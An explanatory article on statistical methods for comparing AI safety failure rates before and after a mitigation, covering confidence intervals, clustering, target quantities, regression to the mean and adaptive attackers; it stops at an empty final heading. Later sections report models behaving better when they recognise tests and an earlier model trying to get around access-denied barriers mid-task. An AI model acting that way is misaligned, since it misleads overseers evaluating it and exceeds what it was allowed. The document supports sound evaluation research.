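# Statistical Inference for Comparing AI Safety Metrics Before and After a Mitigation

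## Safety metrics, mitigations and the sources of error in a comparison

Companies that develop AI systems measure how often those systems do something harmful, change them to make the harm rarer, and then measure again. Statistical inference is the use of a limited set of measurements to draw conclusions about cases nobody tested. In a before-and-after comparison, it is used to estimate how much of the difference could have come from chance and how much from causes other than the change to the system.

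A *safety metric* is a number that summarises how often or how badly a system does something unsafe. A *mitigation* is any change meant to reduce a harm, such as retraining the model, adding a filter, rewriting the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), or restricting the product. A *version* is the system with its model, filters, instructions and settings all fixed.

A developer sends a chat assistant 500 harmful test requests, or *prompts*, and it complies with 100 of them, or 20%. The developer then changes the assistant, sends the new version another 500 prompts, and finds that it complies with 65, or 13%. The safety metric here is a *failure rate*, and its unit is the answer. The *judge*, which determines which answers count as compliance, can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or, very commonly, another language model.

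The developer's two percentages, 20% and 13%, are estimates, and the comparison that matters is between the quantities they estimate, such as the rate at which each version would comply with all requests of some defined kind. Statisticians call such a quantity the estimand; a plainer name is *target quantity*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore object to saying that the developer is comparing 20% with 13%.

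### What can produce the gap

A fall from 20% to 13% has at least six possible explanations, and several can operate at once.

| Source | What would have happened in the example | Does more data shrink it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | The new version does comply less often | No, but more data makes it easier to see |
| Choice of prompts | The second 500 prompts were easier to refuse | Yes if this was the luck of the draw; no if the set was skewed |
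| Random variation in answers | Some prompts that drew compliance on one run would draw refusal on the next | Yes |
| Changed judge | The judge now labels fewer answers unsafe | No |
| Changed user population | In live traffic, newer users make milder requests | No |
| Adaptation | People have reworded their requests to get round the mitigation | No |

Answers vary randomly because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called the temperature. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), answers flipped between refusal and compliance at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one, and a single answer per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. This variation matters a lot when judging whether one particular prompt is safe, but less for an average, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel. If 50 of the 500 prompts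 each had an even chance of failing and the rest always gave the same result, the failure rate would typically move by about 0.7 percentage points from run to run.

Measurement errors do not cancel in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates still average 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more failures than it falsely reports for the first system and does the reverse for the second. A mitigation can create the same problem by altering the style of the answers, which leads the same judge to make different mistakes. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two common judge models on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks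 and up to 24% across models.

Other details of the test set-up can distort a comparison in the same way. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied the template that formats the conversation, the numerical precision and the filter on permitted characters, details that many papers never mention. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time across reasonable choices, and 47% of the time when they left out the system message. The 14-point spread among reasonable choices is twice the seven-point gap in the example. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate is a property of the combination of model, attack method, scoring rule, assumed attacker and sampling procedure, so a change in any of the last four can change the rate without any change to the model.

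A change in the user population affects only data from real use, because a fixed set of test prompts has no users. Adaptation by attackers is a problem for both kinds of data. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, an attack that adds a machine-optimised string of characters to the prompt. R2D2 also held up fairly well against other attacks that pursue the same kind of target text, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. A test using only GCG prompts would have overstated how well the training protects against attackers who can switch methods, and adding more GCG prompts would not have corrected this.

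### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

For the part of the gap that chance can explain, there is a standard toolkit. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a failure rate p measured on n independent answers, one to a prompt, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for a rate of 20% and 1.5 points for a rate of 13%. When each version is tested on a separately drawn set of prompts, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, √(1.8² + 1.5²), or about 2.3 points. If both versions answer the same prompts, a paired formula applies and usually gives a smaller figure. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

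A 95% *confidence interval* runs from roughly 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the seven-point fall, the interval is 2.4 to 11.6 points. With the same percentages but only 100 prompts per version, it would run from a 3-point worsening to a 17-point improvement. Samples of that size are common. Beyer and colleagues say that safety datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and calculate that 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts give an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. The simple formula agrees closely with their exact method when the rate is near one half, but it fails for rare events, since zero observed failures would give a standard error of zero.

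The "95%" describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If many teams repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the calculation's assumptions held. This does not mean that any one published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

The same arithmetic gives the *p-value*, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two versions had the same true failure rate and every other assumption in the calculation were correct. In the example it is about 0.003 with 500 prompts per version and about 0.18 with 100. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

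Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value depends on "every other assumption" behind the test as well as the assumption of no effect. A p-value of 0.003 means that the data would be surprising if all the assumptions were true, but it does not show which one is false. It might be the assumption of no effect, but it could equally be that the judge stayed the same, that the answers were independent, or that the developer would have published the result whatever it was. They also warn against reading a high p-value as evidence of no effect. A p-value of 0.18 is no evidence that the mitigation failed, since the same data are compatible with a large improvement. A p-value is also not the probability that the mitigation did nothing. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*,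 a review of 55 studies, found these errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical education.

All three tools rest on an imagined repetition of the study, and their results depend on what would change in that repetition. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The variance of a single score is then the sum of *prompt variance*, the spread due to which prompts were drawn, and *answer variance*, the spread due to the model answering the same prompt differently each time. If a claim concerns only the 500 prompts in the test, prompt variance drops out of the calculation and the interval becomes narrower. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates the result on a fixed set of questions from the result over the wider universe of similar questions, and points out that two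 models can differ clearly on the fixed set without a clear difference on the wider one. A developer making a claim about harmful requests in general needs the wider interval that includes prompt variance.

### Why correlated observations count for less

The formula for the standard error requires independent observations, meaning that knowing one result doesn't help predict another. Safety data are rarely independent, because observations tend to come in *clusters* of similar results, and a second observation from the same cluster partly repeats the information in the first.

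The size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Take m observations from one cluster, each with variance s², and let any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum has m terms equal to s² and m(m − 1) terms equal to r·s², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent observations would give s²/m. Clustering multiplies this by the factor in square brackets, called the *design effect*. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

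Suppose 500 people each hold 20 conversations with an assistant, and whether a failure occurs has a correlation of 0.05 between two conversations of the same person. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so even this small correlation nearly halves the effective sample size, from 10,000 conversations to 10,000 / 1.95, or about 5,100. At a failure rate of 13%, the standard error rises from 0.34 to 0.47 percentage points.

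Each additional conversation from the same user adds less information. With 100 conversations each, the 500 users would supply 50,000 conversations, equivalent to about 8,400 independent ones, and no number of further conversations could raise that figure above 500 / 0.05 = 10,000. The same 50,000 conversations spread over 2,500 users would be equivalent to about 25,600 independent ones. The ceiling of 1/r per cluster applies to judges too. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times, and treating the ten ratings as independent understated the standard error by a factor of 2.7 at the median, which makes ten ratings equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent ones.

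The correlation r is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, explain that the effective sample size is the number of patients if those in the same practice are no more alike than those in different practices, and the number of practices if all patients within a practice are identical. They measured 112 variables in 73 practices and found a median correlation of 0.0185 and a maximum of 0.288. With those values, the 10,000 conversations in the example above would have effective sample sizes of 7,400 and 1,500. These medical figures can't be used to estimate r for chat users, but they show how widely r can vary between outcomes in one population, so a study should estimate it from its own data.

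### Four kinds of correlation in safety data

*Repeated answers to one prompt* are correlated, sometimes strongly, because some prompts nearly always draw a refusal and others almost never do. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. The resulting design effect is 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. This correction suits an average over prompts, but it would be wrong for a comparison of models that all answered the same prompts, because sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise.

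The correction is impossible when a report does not make clear whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reports a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, because the card does not give the number of harmful answers. It does report that about half of the sampled answers to one of the four prompts went wrong, which illustrates correlation within a prompt.

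*Related prompts* are different prompts with a common origin, such as paraphrases of one request, fillings of one template, or translations of one question. Kaur calculates that families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have an effective sample size of 29% of the number of prompts. Miller measured the effect on ordinary capability tests and found that the correct standard error was 1.1 times the naive one on RACE-H, 1.9 times on a set of multilingual mathematics questions, and 3.05 times on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage. Because variance is the square of the standard error, DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as a thousand independent ones. Adding paraphrases helps little, so the test needs prompts from more independent origins. The number of available origins can be a hard limit, because an evaluation often draws on only two to ten sources,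 according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), and with so few clusters even the standard corrections tend to underestimate the standard error.

*Repeated use by one person* produces correlated results because the same habits, interests and intent shape each prompt. One user who spends an evening trying to extract the same forbidden instructions can contribute dozens of failures. The prompts may look unrelated, in which case an analyst without user identifiers cannot detect the clustering.

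*Successive weeks in one region* resemble each other because whatever raised the failure rate last week, such as a news event or a jailbreak shared on a local forum, is often still there this week. Adding users does not help, since the disturbance reaches all of them. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002) showed how badly this can mislead in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* They took 21 years of data on women's wages in US states, assigned invented laws to states at random, and compared the change in "affected" states with the change elsewhere. The usual method found an effect for up to 45% of these laws, whereas a sound test should find one for 5%.

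Wages may drift more slowly than a weekly failure rate, so the 45% figure is not a forecast for safety data. The same problem can still arise, because a mitigation normally switches on once and stays on, and a slow drift that straddles that date looks like an effect. If the drift is slow enough, forty weeks of data from two regions can provide little more information than two observations. The simple design effect also fits poorly here because it assumes the same correlation between every pair of observations, while in the wage data the correlation fell from 0.51 at one year's distance to 0.33 at three. For studies that span several periods, *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) instead estimates one correlation for patients in the same practice and period and another for patients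 in the same practice at different times.

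## Choosing the quantity to compare and the kind of study

A mitigation can have several correct effect sizes that differ widely, because each measures a different quantity. Before calculating an interval, a developer therefore has to define the target quantity by specifying the system, population, unit and scale.

### One update, three effect sizes

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three measures of improvement for conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92%. In real use, undesired answers became an estimated 65% less frequent. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from the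 updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

OpenAI reported the same three measures for two other areas. The table lists the test results as failures instead of successes, which makes them easier to compare with the other columns.

| Area | Undesired answers on the automated test | Relative fall on that test | Relative fall in production | Relative fall found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
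| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) |

For psychosis and mania, the number 65 appears in both the test and production results by coincidence. On the test, failures fell by 65 percentage *points*, which is 89% of their earlier level. In production, they fell by 65% of their earlier level, which OpenAI did not publish.

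The baselines also differ, since the automated test and the production estimate compare the new model with the August 15 version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model did, the new model would show a smaller improvement over GPT-4o.

The populations also differ. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad answers, and warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. The production estimate covers real conversations, as far as OpenAI's systems can detect them. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the production figure to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so the figure reflects a change to the whole product.

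Finally, language models graded the automated test, while psychiatrists and psychologists graded the clinical comparison and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Even small changes to a judge can change the measured rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the instructions to one judge model.

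OpenAI published no confidence intervals for any of these figures. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists test scores to three decimal places but gives no intervals, and the company's follow-up, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), contains no new before-and-after figures. The omission hardly matters for the automated test, because with 1,000 independent conversations, the 95% interval around the 65-point change would extend only about 3 points either way.

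It matters much more for the clinicians' ratings. The three values of n add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that experts reviewed "more than 1,800 model responses", so n seems to count answers from all the models together. An interval for a ratio of two failure rates p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ answers, starts from the standard error of its logarithm:

SE(ln(p₂/p₁)) = √( (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) )

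OpenAI does not give the two rates. If each model supplied half of the 677 answers and 40% of GPT-4o's were undesired, the 39% reduction would have an interval from 23% to 51%. If only 20% were undesired, the interval would run from 13% to 57%. Chance could therefore explain the spread between the clinicians' 39%, 42% and 52%, so those figures are weak evidence about which area improved most.

### These prompts, or all prompts like them

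*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report behind the announcement described earlier, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions like them. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

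Both quantities usually have the same estimate, the average over the test, but their standard errors differ. Take N prompts with R answers to each, and let B be the prompt variance and W the answer variance of a single answer. The variance of the average is then

- for these prompts only: W / (NR)
- for all prompts like them: (B + W/R) / N

Collecting more answers per prompt can shrink the variance for the fixed set of prompts towards zero, but the variance for the wider population will still include B/N.

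Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of ignoring the distinction. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 results as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems. The same interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set, because the calculation included lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

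The right target depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends the fixed set when the test itself is of interest, as in an audit of a fixed collection, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items. This applies to a developer who has patched 200 known jailbreaks and wants to know whether those 200 still work. A claim that the patch protects against jailbreaks in general requires both the wider interval and prompts that resemble a random draw from all jailbreaks, because the formula for the wider population assumes a random draw. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems available, so they describe applying their results to the wider population as an idealisation.

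Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) report intervals of the narrower kind in *The Safety Operator*. They optimised the safety instruction given to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and tested the resulting instructions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with five answers to each. The strongest instruction lowered the attack success rate by 3.86 percentage points (95% interval 0.99 to 6.73).

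To get this interval, they subtracted the old instruction's success rate from the new one's in each of the five rounds of answers. They then took the mean of the five differences, plus or minus 2.776 × s/√5, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and 2.776 replaces the usual 1.96 because there are only five differences. The published interval implies that s was about 2.3 points. Every round used the same 100 harmful requests, so s reflects the randomness of the answers and not the choice of requests, as Dherin and colleagues state.

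They rely instead on having kept the test requests out of the optimisation. This guards against an instruction that works only on the requests used to tune it, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with another 100 requests. The change could be considerable. When they randomly divided their 300 pairs of requests into three sets, attack success under the same instruction differed by up to 5.2 points between sets, and refusals of harmless requests by up to 8.0 points. They then balanced the sets to remove most of these gaps.

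A rough calculation shows how large the missing part is. Under the original instruction, attack success on the test set was 13.81%, with a reported interval of about ±1.45 points. Of the 100 harmful requests, 75 never succeeded in baseline runs, 11 succeeded less than half the time and 14 succeeded at least half the time. If the 11 succeeded 20% of the time and the 14 succeeded 80% of the time, variation between requests alone would give an interval of ±5.4 points, nearly four times as wide as the reported one. The difference in attack success between two instructions would vary less, because both are tested on the same requests, but how much less can't be calculated from the published averages.

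### Answers, conversations or users

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures cover the same traffic, and the sevenfold gap comes only from counting users instead of messages.

The choice of unit can also change the apparent effect of a mitigation. Suppose 1,000 users hold 10,000 conversations in a week, of which 100 contain a failure. Three persistent users account for 60 of the failures, and 40 other users have one each. A limit on repeated attempts prevents all the failures from the three persistent users and has no effect on anyone else. The failure rate per conversation falls by 60%, from 1% to 0.4%, but the share of users who experience a failure falls by only 7%, from 4.3% to 4.0%. The rate per conversation is more relevant if each failure reveals dangerous information, and the rate per user is more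 relevant if the concern is how many people are harmed.

Repeated attempts raise the same problem. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries, so the failure rate per query fell by 94%. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall from 98% to 19%, or by 81%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals, so the developer should measure the chance of at least one success directly. OpenAI does this in a separate test of multi-turn jailbreaks, which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

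### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Suppose one mitigation lowers a failure rate from 2% to 1% and another lowers it from 0.02% to 0.01%. The *ratio* of the new rate to the old one is 0.5 in both cases, but the *absolute difference* is 1 percentage point for the first and 0.01 percentage points for the second. Per million answers, the first prevents 10,000 failures and the second prevents 100. Anyone weighing a mitigation against its cost needs the absolute difference and the number of answers the mitigation applies to.

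A ratio can carry over from one population to another even when the absolute difference does not. A filter that catches half of all failures, wherever they come from, has a ratio of 0.5 both on a hard test and in ordinary traffic, although the absolute differences are far apart. But the ratio can also change between populations. OpenAI's test result for psychosis and mania would predict that 11 of every 100 earlier failures remained in production, whereas its production estimate implies 35.

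A ratio of rates also depends on whether the analyst counts failures or successes. On the self-harm test, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, a relative gain of 18%, while non-compliance fell from 23% to 9%, a relative reduction of 61%. The *odds ratio* avoids this asymmetry. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides the odds after the change by the odds before it. For the self-harm test, the odds ratio is 3.0 for compliance and 0.33 for non-compliance, and each is the reciprocal of the other.

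Many regression models produce odds ratios, which readers easily mistake for ratios of rates. The two are nearly equal when failures are rare. A fall from 2% to 1%, for example, has a rate ratio of 0.5 and an odds ratio of 0.495. They differ much more when failures are common. The fall from 73% to 8% has a rate ratio of 0.11 and an odds ratio of 0.03, so a report could describe it as a fall of 65 percentage points, an 89% fall in the rate or a 97% fall in the odds. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a report publishes both underlying rates. OpenAI published only a percentage reduction for production traffic, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many bad answers the update prevented.

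### Averages, worst groups and training methods

The addendum to the GPT-5 system card covers 13 categories of disallowed content. The simple average of their safe-answer rates rose from 74.6% to 87.8%, but about two thirds of that rise came from two categories, mental health and emotional reliance. Extremism got slightly worse, falling from 93.3% to 92.5%. OpenAI gives no sample sizes there, so a reader can't tell whether the 0.8-point drop is larger than chance error.

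An average over categories measures overall performance only if its weights suit the purpose, such as each category's share of traffic or the severity of its harms. If nobody should be left badly protected, the comparison should focus on the worst category. This can be the one with the lowest score, which rose from 27.3% (mental health) to 70.6% (threatening harassment), or the one with the largest deterioration, which was extremism. Both quantities are harder to estimate than an average, because the worst of 13 noisy results is likely to look bad partly by chance.

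A claim that a training method reduces harm concerns the models the method would produce, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know only about that one. Training again with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) states that its intervals capture variation across test prompts but exclude variation between training seeds and errors by the judge. Such intervals support a claim about the models tested, but extending it to the method requires several training runs.

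### A companion metric for cost

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any test of harmful compliance. Every harm metric therefore needs a second metric alongside it that gets worse when a mitigation is too broad. The usual choice is the refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Dherin and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3 1B show the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. With no safety instruction, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time and the model refused 11.6% of harmless requests. A one-sentence instruction changed these rates to 13.8% and 19.6%, and a 275-word instruction changed them to 4.6% and 44.6%. A comparison of attack success alone would favor the long instruction.

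Dherin and colleagues also added a second, hand-written sentence to the short instruction. Attack success fell by 3.75 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.96 points. The value of this trade-off depends on how common each kind of request is. If a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless borderline ones, the extra sentence would prevent about 38 harmful answers and cause about 596 needless refusals. A developer might still accept this to prevent instructions on building weapons, but probably not to prevent mild insults.

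The companion metric should measure something the mitigation could plausibly damage, and refusals are only one possibility. After OpenAI's October update, the model's rate of invented answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. The training on distress may not have caused either change, and OpenAI again gives no intervals, but a report limited to mental-health scores would have omitted both results.

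### Matching the question to a study

A developer can run both versions on a test set before release and repeat the comparison easily, because it requires no users. The result applies to the test's prompts and conditions, which may not match those users encounter. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a replay method OpenAI developed to get closer to real use. It cuts off past conversations at a certain point and has the new model write only the next answer. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in failure rates 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. But the recorded users cannot react to the new answers, so replay cannot show whether people would rephrase a refused request or stop using the product.

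Those reactions appear only in live use. A randomised rollout assigns users at random to the old or new version, so news events and changes in the user population affect both groups alike. When a mitigation reaches a whole country or product at once, the best available comparison is often with groups that did not receive it, over the same period. OpenAI does not mention randomisation or an untreated group for its 65% production figure, so changes in who was using ChatGPT, or in how well OpenAI detected the relevant conversations, could account for part of the fall.

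| Question | Study | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version fail less often on these prompts, or on prompts of this kind? | Both versions on a test set | The difference between versions under test conditions, but not how often failures occur in use |
| How often would the new version's next answer fail in conversations like recent ones? | Replay of past conversations | The expected failure rate in recent traffic, as long as users go on writing as they did before |
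| What happens to failures in real use when users receive the new version? | Randomised rollout | The effect of the change, including users' reactions, for the users and period studied |
| What did a mitigation do after it reached a whole region or product at once? | Comparison over time with untreated groups | The effect of the change, if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend |

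## Prompts chosen for difficulty and prompts sampled from real use

Developers usually test a mitigation on prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures. Ordinary prompts rarely cause them, so measuring a failure rate on ordinary prompts takes far more answers. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test consists of real user prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. In its hate category, 15.9% of GPT-5.1's answers were unsafe, whereas *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports 38 per 100,000 in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. A thousand of the difficult prompts would therefore yield as many failures as about 418,000 ordinary ones.

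A drawback of difficult prompts is that their results can move differently from results in real use. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, unsafe answers in the sexual content category fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the difficult prompts but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 in real traffic. Some of that rise may be due to a change in what users asked for, but a developer who looked only at the difficult prompts would have expected an improvement.

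### Regression to the mean

A test set made up of the old version's failures will make almost any new version look better, even one identical to the old. For example, if a developer runs a model once on each of 1,000 prompts, keeps the prompts it failed on, and later reruns the unchanged model on those, it will probably fail on fewer of them.

| Prompts | Chance of failure | Expected failures in the first run | Expected failures when those prompts run again |
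|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2% | 18 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| All 1,000 | 6.8% on average | 68 | 25.4 |

On the 68 selected prompts, the failure rate appears to fall from 100% to 37% with no mitigation. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one next time, because the first result was partly luck.

The size of the effect depends on how much prompts differ. A prompt with failure probability p enters the set with probability p and then fails again with probability p, so the expected rate on the second run is the average of p² divided by the average of p. If p̄ is the average failure rate and B is the prompt variance, that equals

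p̄ + B / p̄

Here B is 0.0207, which gives a second-run failure rate of 0.068 + 0.305, or 37%. The rate would be 6.8% if every prompt had the same chance of failure, because B would then be zero, and 100% if every prompt either always failed or never did. Stricter selection helps only partly. If the developer had kept only prompts that failed twice in a row, the failure rate would still fall from 100% to 49% on a third run.

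The same illusion makes a working mitigation look more effective than it is. If a mitigation halves the chance of failure on every prompt, the new version will fail on about 19% of the selected prompts. Compared with the original 100%, that looks like an 81% reduction instead of 50%.

A fresh baseline run removes this error. The developer discards the answers used for selection and runs the old version again on the selected prompts. The rates are then 37% for the old version and 19% for the new one, which gives the correct ratio. The 19-point drop still applies only to this difficult set, since the rate across all 1,000 prompts falls by 3.4 points.

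Even with a fresh baseline, the comparison on selected prompts is still biased. Suppose an update fixes the 100 weak prompts, so that they now fail 2% of the time, but creates an equal weakness on 100 others. The overall failure rate stays at 6.8%. On the 68 selected prompts, however, the old version's fresh rate is 37% and the new version's is about 3%, because many of those prompts come from the old weak group and hardly any come from the new one.

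To avoid this, the developer can use separate prompts for selection and measurement. The developer uses the old failures to identify which kinds of request cause trouble, and draws new prompts of those kinds without looking at how either version answers them. The sample should include some kinds of request that caused no trouble before, since a new weakness could appear there.

Both versions should also run at the same time, with the same judge and settings. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. For the same reason, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* recalculated GPT-5's scores on the difficult prompts instead of copying them from its original system card.

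### Tuning on the test prompts

A developer who tries several mitigations on one test set and keeps the best will overestimate how well it works. Suppose 20 candidate system prompts all have a true failure rate of 20%, and the developer measures each one's rate on 500 test prompts, with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the chance errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 16.7%. On a new set of prompts, the chosen system prompt would be expected to fail 20% of the time.

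Training on the test prompts, or on similar ones, has a stronger effect because the model can learn patterns specific to that test. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the conference version of their paper on safety evaluations, report that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust when the test prompts come from the same dataset as its training data, or a similar one. They recommend that dataset makers provide fixed, non-overlapping training and test sets and release new held-out prompts regularly, for example every quarter.

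OpenAI built two of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card after the model had finished training. In one, the model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, in the middle of a task. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra tried in 19%. Astra can't have trained on those exact prompts because the test didn't exist during training, but it may have trained on similar situations.

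### Attackers who adapt

As the R2D2 case showed, a test with fixed attacks can overstate protection against attackers who switch methods. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%, and a mitigation cuts the first to 3% without affecting the second. A test containing only the first kind would show a 90% fall in the success rate. Attackers who switch to the second kind still succeed 20% of the time, so their success rate falls by only a third.

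Prompt selection makes the problem worse when the attacks were developed against the old version. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for Astra uses prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so the company says lower scores for those earlier models are expected. Part of Astra's advantage on this test comes from the choice of prompts.

OpenAI took two steps to reduce these biases. It took half of the fixed prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data for Astra. In the multi-turn test from the previous section, it used attackers that adapted to each reply and differed considerably from those used in training. Astra also improved on earlier models in the multi-turn test, which is better evidence about determined attackers than a high score on the fixed set, but this evidence covers only the strategies those automated attackers can find.

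### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave better when they recognise a test. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 was given transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. The model identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

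Unprompted reasoning about being tested is rarer than recognising a test when asked, but it is still much more common in tests than in real use. In a group of tests for scheming, 26.8% of cases included written reasoning that the model's alignment was under evaluation, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

The main danger in a before-and-after comparison is that the new version may recognise tests more often than the old one. Suppose both versions fail on 10% of the prompts they do not recognise as tests and 2% of those they do. If the old version recognises 20% of the test prompts and the new one recognises 60%, the measured failure rate falls from 8.4% to 5.2%, although nothing has changed for users.

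Versions differ in how often they recognise that they are being tested. In results included in the GPT-6 Astra card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests are not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

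### Forecasting failure rates by replaying conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, the replay method introduced in the previous section, which tests a model on a random sample of real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes the procedure, which starts with a uniform sample of user messages from recent traffic. The candidate model then writes a new reply to each message, given the *prefix*, the researchers' term for the conversation up to and including that message.

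An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind they want to track, the researchers then give the judge a fixed set of instructions and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast for real use. After release, they apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. The sample included only ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts apply most directly to the remaining traffic.

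For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

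### How accurate the forecasts were

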